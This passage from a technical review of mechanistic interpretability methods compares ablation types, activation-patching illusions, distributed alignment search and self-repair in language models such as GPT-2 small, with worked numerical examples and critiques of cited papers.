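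Suppose the hypothesis is that a head conveys only whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. For each sentence, the researcher replaces the head's output with its output on a random sentence whose subject has the same number. The two sentences will usually differ in words, length and topic. If the model still chooses the right verb form as often as before, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. If it does worse, the head conveys something else that matters. Ordinary resample ablation tests the simplest hypothesis of this kind, that the component carries nothing relevant, so its output on any other input will do.

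Causal scrubbing began at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its series of posts, *Causal Scrubbing*, applies the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks sequences of parentheses. A hypothesis can pass the test by being vague. If the hypothesis is that every detail of every activation matters, no activations can be interchanged, so the model's behaviour can't change.

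### When the choice changes the answer

If a component's average output is zero, zero and mean ablation are the same. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) report results in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that seem to fit this. For each of 67 points of English grammar, they found the 1% of units (single numbers in the residual stream) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated those units in seven models and measured how much worse each model became at preferring the grammatical sentence.

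In five models, the drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of at least 0.988 across the 67 points. The correlation was 0.766 in Google's Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Mean activations in the five models were about 0.0001 or less in size, while those in GPT-2 XL were often well away from zero.

But Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe calculating one average over all units in all layers and writing it into every ablated unit, whereas mean ablation usually replaces each unit's value with that unit's own average. Large positive and negative values cancel in an average over all units, so it can be close to zero even if hardly any unit's own average is. The high correlations mainly show that writing 0.0001 has the same effect as writing 0, not how well zero ablation would agree with the usual mean ablation.

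Zero ablation of the selected units lowered the models' accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. With the shared average as the replacement, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8 points. The effect of the selected units barely changed, but their margin over random units fell from about 6 points to 2. Without the comparison with random units, the second experiment would have seemed to fully confirm the first.

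Guo and colleagues compared zero ablation with replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt. On the factual task, the first MLP block's score under swapping was 2.31 times its score under zero ablation, and they conclude that the block carries content about the prompt. On the Mary-and-John task, zeroing the same block's output did more damage than swapping it.

In the worked example, with a linear later step, swapping does damage equal to twice the variance, and zero ablation does damage equal to the variance plus *μ*². Swapping therefore does more damage whenever the variance exceeds *μ*², and the ratio can't exceed 2. A ratio of 2.31 is consistent with a block whose average output hardly matters at that position. Nonlinear later layers or sampling error could explain the small excess over 2. The constant part of the block's output presumably matters more on the Mary-and-John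 task.

Guo and colleagues stress that this block ranked first of the 24 attention layers and MLP blocks in the factual task under swapping, but ninth under zero ablation. In their appendix, however, it also ranks first under zero ablation, apparently when they score both methods by squared change. The difference in rank may therefore be due more to the scoring than to the replacement.

They also repeated the comparison with mean ablation in place of zero ablation. Swapping again scored higher (0.170 against 0.103), which they take as confirmation that the block carries content. This is weak support, because under the linear account swapping should score twice as high as mean ablation for any component whose output varies at all. The observed ratio is 1.65.

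### The case for zero ablation

Many researchers regard zero ablation as too harsh. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component may push later, relevant ones off-distribution and so exaggerate the irrelevant component's importance. In the paper's experiments, models cut down to the components needed for one task had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain performance.

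Park and colleagues defend zero ablation for testing what happens when a group of attention heads is switched off completely. The heads they studied became active when models were trained to reason through mathematics problems. A good mean ablation needs reference inputs that match the test input in wording and token position, and long mathematical answers differ too much in length, content and stage of reasoning to provide them.

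They also found in a pilot experiment that mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ablating five "reasoning" heads lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50, and ablating five heads associated with the original model did the same. The reference average may be at fault, as they suggest, but we would expect the same result if the two groups mattered equally. A method's ability to separate two groups is not evidence that it does so correctly.

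Zero ablation did separate them on the same problems. Removing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and removing the original model's heads lowered it to 53.0, so the supposedly less specialised group mattered more. Removing a third group, which Park and colleagues had found using trivia questions, reduced every score to zero in this model. In a version with 7 billion parameters, removing the corresponding group lowered the score on the competition problems only from 81.9 to 79.5. The smaller model may depend on those heads for every task, or its later layers may be unable to function when those heads write zero. Park and colleagues claim only that a large drop shows necessity under complete removal.

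Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call zero ablation a clear test of necessity. In the first version of the worked example, zero ablation gives 101, but an engineer could delete the head and bring the figure down to 1 by adding 10 to the later step. Zero ablation therefore tests necessity in a narrower sense, which is the right one for someone who plans to delete a component and change nothing else.

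### Removing part of a part

All these methods overwrite the component's output completely. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applies a stricter standard. It counts a part as unimportant on a given input only if ablating it by any amount, alone or together with other unimportant parts, leaves the model's output unchanged.

Setting a component's output to zero can miss its effect on the result. Suppose a component outputs 2, and a later step subtracts 1 and squares the answer. The result is 1, and it is still 1 when the component's output is set to zero, but it falls to 0 when the output is halved. Removing components together can also hide their effects. If one component outputs 5 and another outputs −5, removing both leaves their sum at 0, while removing only one changes it by 5.

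The parts that Bushnaq and colleagues study are pieces of a network's weight matrices, which add up to the original matrices. A small trained network assigns each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for the current input. They then multiply the piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) · *r*,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and nothing, and one with an importance of 0.6 stays above 60%. Nobody could check every combination of strengths, so training samples them at random. It penalises any change in the output, and it also penalises high importance values, so that as few pieces as possible count as important.

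Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered them. They had not yet applied it to language models. Under this standard, finding that a component is unimportant is strong evidence, because the network still works when the component is removed in many different ways. Finding that a component is important is weaker evidence, because running it at half strength may take the network as far from normal operation as setting its output to zero.

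### From the measurement to the intact model

Li and Janson's inequality implies that if zero, mean or resample ablation has little effect, optimal ablation must also have little effect on the same inputs and by the same measure. A small effect from any of these three therefore shows that the model can do without the component's information about those inputs. It does not show that the component contributes nothing when it is present, because other components may make up for the loss, as they did when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

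A large effect is harder to interpret. Zero ablation may cause one by removing a constant that the rest of the model relies on, mean ablation by inserting an average that the component never produces, and resampling by inserting information that is false for the current input. To conclude that the model needs the component's output to vary with the input, a researcher needs a large effect under optimal ablation, which shows that no constant could adequately replace that output. Showing that the model needs one particular piece of information from the component requires counterfactual prompts that differ only in that information.

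Zero ablation is the right test for the opposite claim, that the component could be deleted outright. A small effect under mean or optimal ablation is not enough to support that claim. In the first worked example, both methods give an effect of 1, but deleting the head would change the result by about 10 on every input.

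## When an intervention works through a route the model does not normally use

Activation patching can give later components inputs they never normally receive, even though the inserted values come from a real run. This can happen because researchers often replace only part of an activation. They choose a direction in the space of a component's outputs, change the activation along that direction to match another run, and leave the rest alone. The model may never produce such a mixture by itself. Later components can then respond to it in a way they never do on ordinary text, and the model may still give the answer the researcher predicted.

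### Two directions that do nothing separately

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how an intervention can work through a route the model does not normally use. Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 on prompts of type A and −1 on prompts of type B, but has no effect on anything later in the model. The second is 0 on every prompt, but raising it would switch the model's answer to the one for A.

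Copying the first number from an A run into a B run does nothing, because later components don't use it. Copying the second does nothing, because it is 0 in both runs, and copying both does nothing either. But patching along the direction halfway between them does change the answer. For a direction *d* of length 1, the patched activation is

*b* + ((*a* − *b*) · *d*) *d*,

where *a* and *b* are the activations in the two runs. Here *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (−1, 0) and *d* is (1, 1)/√2, which gives (0, 1). The patch takes the sum of the two numbers from the A run and keeps their difference from the B run, and the only way to satisfy both is to raise the second number to 1. No prompt ever does that. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

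Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. The four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name mainly signal whether that name came first or second. The researchers looked for a direction that carries this signal using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the intended answers. They searched two places between the four heads and the name movers: the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and the residual stream just after that MLP.

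| What they patched | Drop in logit difference, MLP | Drop in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A drop above 100% means that the patched model favours the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, the disconnected part is what the three name movers can't read. Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP activation didn't reduce it at all. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's 3,072 hidden values pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the MLP's output.

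Another explanation is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch disturbed only one. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They also argue that such directions should exist in almost any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

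The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL's MLPs along which patching made the model complete a statement about one subject with the answer for another, even though patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that these patches are closely related to ROME, which edits facts by changing an MLP's output matrix. This would explain why other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

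### How strong the evidence is

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion", because they think the geometry simply reflects how networks spread information over many neurons. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so a direction might not work for other pairs.

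Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because several components often contribute to one signal. Still, neither team believes that this MLP normally carries the position signal. Relying on the logit difference could have misled a researcher here, but counting changed answers would not have.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it rejects good directions. They use a toy network from the original paper that turns an input *x* into (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the input to the output, so copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives the output 5. After removing the disconnected part of that direction, Wu and colleagues get only 1.8.

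They get 1.8 because removing that part shortens the direction and they don't restore its length. With the length restored, the output is 5 again. But restoring the length also gives 5 for the direction that Makelov and colleagues called illusory in this network, so the corrected test doesn't distinguish the two. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in a network this small, where rotating the hidden layer can swap the directions' roles. Their case for GPT-2 depends on treating the MLP as a real unit of the model.

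### Outside the natural range

Many other interventions produce activations unlike those of normal runs. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three methods in Llama-based models: mean-difference patching (adding the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs), DAS, and reconstructions from sparse autoencoders. All three produced activations that were further from natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

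It is hard to patch activations without producing some that the model would not produce naturally. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc. A patch that combines the horizontal coordinate of a point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top produces a point outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that avoids this is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

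An unnatural activation can still be harmless. If the next weight matrix turns the unnatural part into zero, everything after it runs as it would have done anyway. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show the harmful kind. Its score is the sum of three units, and a positive score means class A. The third unit computes

max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄).

The third unit is 0 on all the natural inputs, which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to either B input changes the classification to A. For the second B input, the first unit produces the positive score, as it does for one of the natural A inputs. For the first B input, adding the difference gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the whole score comes from the third unit. An experimenter who recorded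 only the classifications would miss this difference and count both interventions as equally successful.

Such a patch can also have effects that the experiment doesn't detect. In an extended version of the network, the patched activation gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context. They trained DAS to keep its altered activations close to natural ones, which reduced the distance in a Llama-based model without lowering accuracy. They caution, however, that a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden route.

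### Planting hidden routes

Researchers already check whether the activations an intervention produces are close to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defends its interventions partly because the altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patch as suspect if it has a sizeable effect and its activation is unusually far from the component's average. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether such distances can identify interventions that succeed by the wrong route.

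In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions work through a route the model does not normally use, so Liu and Chen planted hidden routes in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit responds only when activity in a later layer goes further in some direction than it does on any benchmark prompt. The units are therefore inactive in normal runs and don't change the model's answers.

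In some versions the planted units wrote directly to the output, while in others they drove one or 64 existing neurons. In the hardest version they drove 128 neurons but kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, mean-difference patches and several forms of DAS. They repeated each intervention with the planted units switched off. If a successful intervention then stopped working, its success had depended on the hidden route.

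The paper's own test clamps each MLP neuron in the layers after the intervention to its range in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. A variant first moves each layer's whole pattern of activity towards the nearest natural patterns. The table gives each method's AUROC among successful interventions. This is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen wrong-route success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

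| Method | Single neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance (scaled by natural variation) | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural patterns, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, the nearest-neighbour distance scored below 0.5 for every model, so interventions that succeeded through the wrong route tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push is enough to trigger a planted route, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the planted units. Distance was more useful for detecting hidden-route activity when failed interventions were included, but a researcher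 usually wants to know whether a successful intervention is genuine.

The high scores for clamping are also less impressive than they look, because three of the four planted versions push neurons out of range, which the test is built to detect. Liu and Chen treat these three as a sanity check. When each neuron stayed in range, simple clamping scored at most 0.70 on the three larger models. The variant did better on most of them, but no method was reliable on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

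### What a search finds

DAS often found the planted routes. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with one of the three more visible kinds of route present, the planted units accounted for most of the decision in 81% to 100% of its successes, depending on the model and the kind of route. On the verb task, this happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but in up to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen excluded from its search the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which activations varied most, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through planted units.

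On the pronoun task in GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of DAS successes that came mainly from planted units, from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted searches, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted units.

These experiments show what DAS does when an easy hidden route exists, but they don't measure how often models have one. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes of a lightly restricted DAS depended heavily on such neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 such successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task did. Liu and Chen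 call these cases candidates for hidden routes, because clamping can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the measurement.

The low figures are far from conclusive. In the models with planted routes, the same criterion detected 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they didn't. Liu and Chen also intervened only in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had advised researchers to search, so the results provide little evidence about directions inside MLPs. They clamped only MLP neurons at the last position, which leaves out routes through attention.

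Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a reason to care about attention. They compare patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the two-number example, patching the halfway direction has an effect of 1, patching the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −1, and patching the whole activation has no effect.

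Standard DAS training rewards larger effects and so favours such parts. In six small unmodified models, the directions it found had larger effects than the whole activation at most of the tested places in the residual stream, including some where the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of the excess came through changes in attention, and most of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the whole activation's effect. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%).

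### How far to trust a successful patch

A successful patch shows that the altered activation can produce the answer, which is enough for someone who only wants to control the output, as in steering. It does not show that the model normally produces the answer this way, and it is even weaker evidence of that when the researcher found the patch by searching for one that works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that in the extreme case, where the search has no limit on the complexity of its mapping, it can match any network to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions.

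Patching a whole activation from a real run doesn't involve searching for a direction, so it is the natural comparison for patching along a learned one. If patching along the direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the extra effect shouldn't count as evidence that the direction captures the concept better. Whole-activation patching has a weakness too, because the rest of the model is still processing a different input. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect also includes interactions with the states of other components, which can hide or inflate a component's importance.

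The most convincing support for a direction comes from evidence that wasn't used to find it. Makelov and colleagues checked which earlier components write to their residual-stream direction, and found the same heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the position signal. They also calculated the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, without using DAS. Its cosine similarity to the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

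## Self-repair in language models

Ablating a component can do little harm because later components change their output in response. In the simplest case, a primary component P does a job and a backup B does it only when P is silent:

*y* = *p* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

Here *p* and *b* are 1 when components P and B are present and 0 when an experimenter has ablated them. With both present, *y* is 1, all of it from P, because the factor 1 − *p* makes the term for the backup, B, zero. Removing P alone leaves *y* at 1 because B takes over, and removing B alone also leaves it at 1, so each single ablation has an effect of 0. Removing both lowers *y* to 0, an effect of 1.

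The interaction between two components is the part of the joint effect that the single effects don't account for:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing P − effect of removing B

The interaction is 1 in the example. It would be 0 if the two components' contributions added together. If the behaviour needed both components, removing either or both would cause a loss of 1, and the interaction would be −1.

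A positive interaction doesn't prove that other components took over the removed one's work, especially if the experimenter measures the effect by counting changed answers. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 logit and three heads supply 0.5 each. Removing one head leaves a lead of 0.5 and the same answer, while removing all three reverses the lead, although no head has changed what it does. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a case like this in models that read both images and text. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed some of the answers, and for 85.5% of those, removing any one head alone left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. But removing single heads did reduce the lead, by 0.2 to 1.7, so those heads were already contributing in the intact model.

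In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), removing certain components of a sorting model one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8%. The paper concludes that the components compensate for one another. They may, but the gap could also arise because small losses don't affect accuracy until they add up to a wrong answer. Changes in logits are better evidence because even small losses affect them.

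### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found self-repair in GPT-2 small by accident, when they removed all three name mover heads to check whether they had missed any similar ones. They then searched the damaged model for heads with a direct effect on the logits and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

In the intact model, only four of the eight backup heads closely resembled the name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause. So the label "backup" describes what these heads do once the name movers are removed better than it describes their function in the intact model.

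*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the contributions shifted. With zero ablation and slightly different prompts, the logit difference fell by 0.28 (11%), from 2.57 to 2.29. The table shows how much each group of components added directly to the logit difference, with the remainder in the "everything else" row.

| Components | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
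|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The rest came from heads outside the group, whose net effect switched from lowering the right answer's score to raising it.

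Much of that second half probably comes from the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution rose after the removal, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. The backups, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers stop.

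The interaction formula also works for groups of heads. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, so the interaction between the groups was 0.72. About half of the original logit difference remained after all eleven were removed, so components other than the eight named backups can also support the task.

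### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which suggests that the earlier result was not limited to one kind of sentence in a small model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

For each prompt, researchers recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts and recorded the direct effects again. They expected each ablation to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it also removes information that later layers might use. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than that.

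In the paper's main example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20 and hardly changed the other attention layers. Late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The amount of compensation was also fairly predictable at some depths. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed attention layer explained 92% of the variation in later layers' compensation, almost all of which came from the MLPs.

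McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why the two responses are easy to confuse. An early component writes a value *u*, and a later one adds something to it. If the later component always subtracts whatever the early one wrote, the result is 0 with or without the early component. If the later component adds *u* only when it is missing, the result is *u* either way. Ablating the early component has no effect in either case, but the early component contributes to the result only in the second.

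### One head at a time on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on general text. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens from the Pile, the collection it was trained on, and they repeated the measurements on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

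self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. When the same head was ablated, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect with no clear relation to the damage from removing it. A statement such as "later layers repair 70% of the loss" can therefore be true on average but unreliable for any particular prediction.

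Some of the repair needs no response from any later head or neuron. Just before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · original logit + (*S*/*S*′) · change in direct effect.

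Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. When the head is removed, the rescaling adds 0.2 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor therefore produces self-repair of 0.19.

Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect in the last layer of the Pythia models, where the attention heads and the MLP run in parallel and only the normalisation follows them. For one such head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

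They estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. The paper sometimes describes this figure as a share of the total self-repair, but it is a share of the direct effect. It also depends on their choice to count values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%, because otherwise a few extreme tokens dominated the average. They advise treating the estimate as a sign that the effect is real, not as a precise measurement.

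Self-repair also comes from neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron reading the head's output subtracts 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron in the final MLP layer that compensated most, out of 11,008, restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some adding to the repair and others reducing it, so the largest responses can add up to more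 than the total repair.

### Finding a backup before it acts

Wang and colleagues could find the backups because they already knew which heads to remove. Gong and colleagues turned that step into a general method. The researcher supplies a set of primary components, *S*, and gives every other component *u* the score

score(*u*) = *E*(removing *u* after removing *S*) − *E*(removing *u* from the intact model).

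*E* measures the size of the change in the model's logits. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores 0, however important it is. A high score means the component matters more because *S* is gone.

The opening example shows why the method needs the second condition. If we add a component N that is also switched on but affects nothing, B and N have the same activation in the intact model, and removing either changes nothing. Their gradients are also the same, because the factor 1 − *p* cancels any small change in B. A score calculated from those measurements must therefore rank B and N equally, and they can be told apart only by removing P. Gong and colleagues prove the general point with a similar construction.

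They also prove that the change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of *S*. With three name movers, each candidate has seven such interactions: three pairs, three triples and one with all four heads. Their method gets the total without calculating each interaction separately. Scoring the 141 candidate heads this way takes 283 passes over the prompts, while calculating the pairs alone would take 567.

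They tested the method on the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had named. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing them from the other heads.

| How the heads are ranked | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
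| Correlation of the head's activity with the name movers', intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

Conditional co-ablation did far better than the standard scores, but the last two rows show that the intact model also contains useful information about backups. The proof does not rule this out, because it concerns a perfectly silent backup and measurements of one component at a time. Real backups are slightly active in the intact model, and their activity and attention can be used to identify them. The attention score requires knowing what a name mover attends to, so it would not help with an unfamiliar task.

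An AUROC of 0.941 still leaves many mistakes when only 8 of 141 candidate heads are backups. Four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, and about six ranked in the top twenty.

Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by removing the name movers, which gives an advantage to any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made another list using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little directly. On this list, their method scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444, so its advantage over single ablation does not come from how Wang and colleagues labeled the heads.

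Several controls support the claim that the method finds backups for these particular heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the logits. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUROC of about 0.40. Holding the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model raised the original score to 0.983. Scores were between 0.941 and 0.974 with zero, mean or resample ablation, or with random replacement values.

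The evidence from other models is much weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight models by removing the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by their method, conditional co-ablation. This did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same induction heads with ten random heads. But removing heads that were important from the start would also do more damage than removing random ones. Averaged over model families, the factor was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation and 6.86 for a gradient-based score that used only the intact model. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the ten chosen by conditional co-ablation.

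They also tested the score against a direct measure of repair in GPT-2 small. They removed a primary set, held one other head at its intact output so that it could not respond, and recorded the further loss. Across twelve combinations of prompts and primary sets, the score's rank correlation with this loss averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven. The method works well on the circuit whose answer researchers already know, but it has not yet shown a clear advantage elsewhere.

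### Backup, release, rescaling or artefact

The same small drop after an ablation can occur because another component takes over the job, a component stops opposing the answer, or the divisor changes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues for the second explanation. It claims that later directions already oppose the removed one in the intact model, and that the measured effect of ablation only reflects the end of that opposition. The paper tests this in four instruction-tuned models and on the Mary-and-John task.

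Release clearly explains many cases, including the negative name movers, the anti-erasure neurons and the late MLPs in the Chinchilla model. It fits the backup name movers less well. The backup L10H6 contributed +0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and +0.21 after the removal, so it had not been opposing the right answer. The removal instead released a restraint on the backup's attention. The factor 1 − *p* is the same kind of restraint in the opening example.

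*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two responses in Pythia-410M by successively removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more, while suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. In a further test, the experimenters removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still responded, but the backups did not. The backups in this model apparently respond to changes that the full ablation causes in other components.

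Rescaling doesn't explain most of the backups' growth in importance either. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed, the named backups kept about 80% of that growth.

It is harder to rule out that self-repair is partly an artefact. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can produce unnatural activations, and that a model's response to them may be accidental. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, then found that part of it came from the division in LayerNorm. Other cases of self-repair may also turn out to be accidental.

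Some results count against self-repair being a general artefact of intervening on a model. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers gradually instead of removing them. When the name movers had lost a quarter of their strength, the backups' outputs were already about 4% larger. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing blocks of an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the blocks computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

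The strongest evidence that the backups compensate for missing name movers is an experiment in which Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other components probably compensated for this loss as well.

### Why models trained without dropout do it

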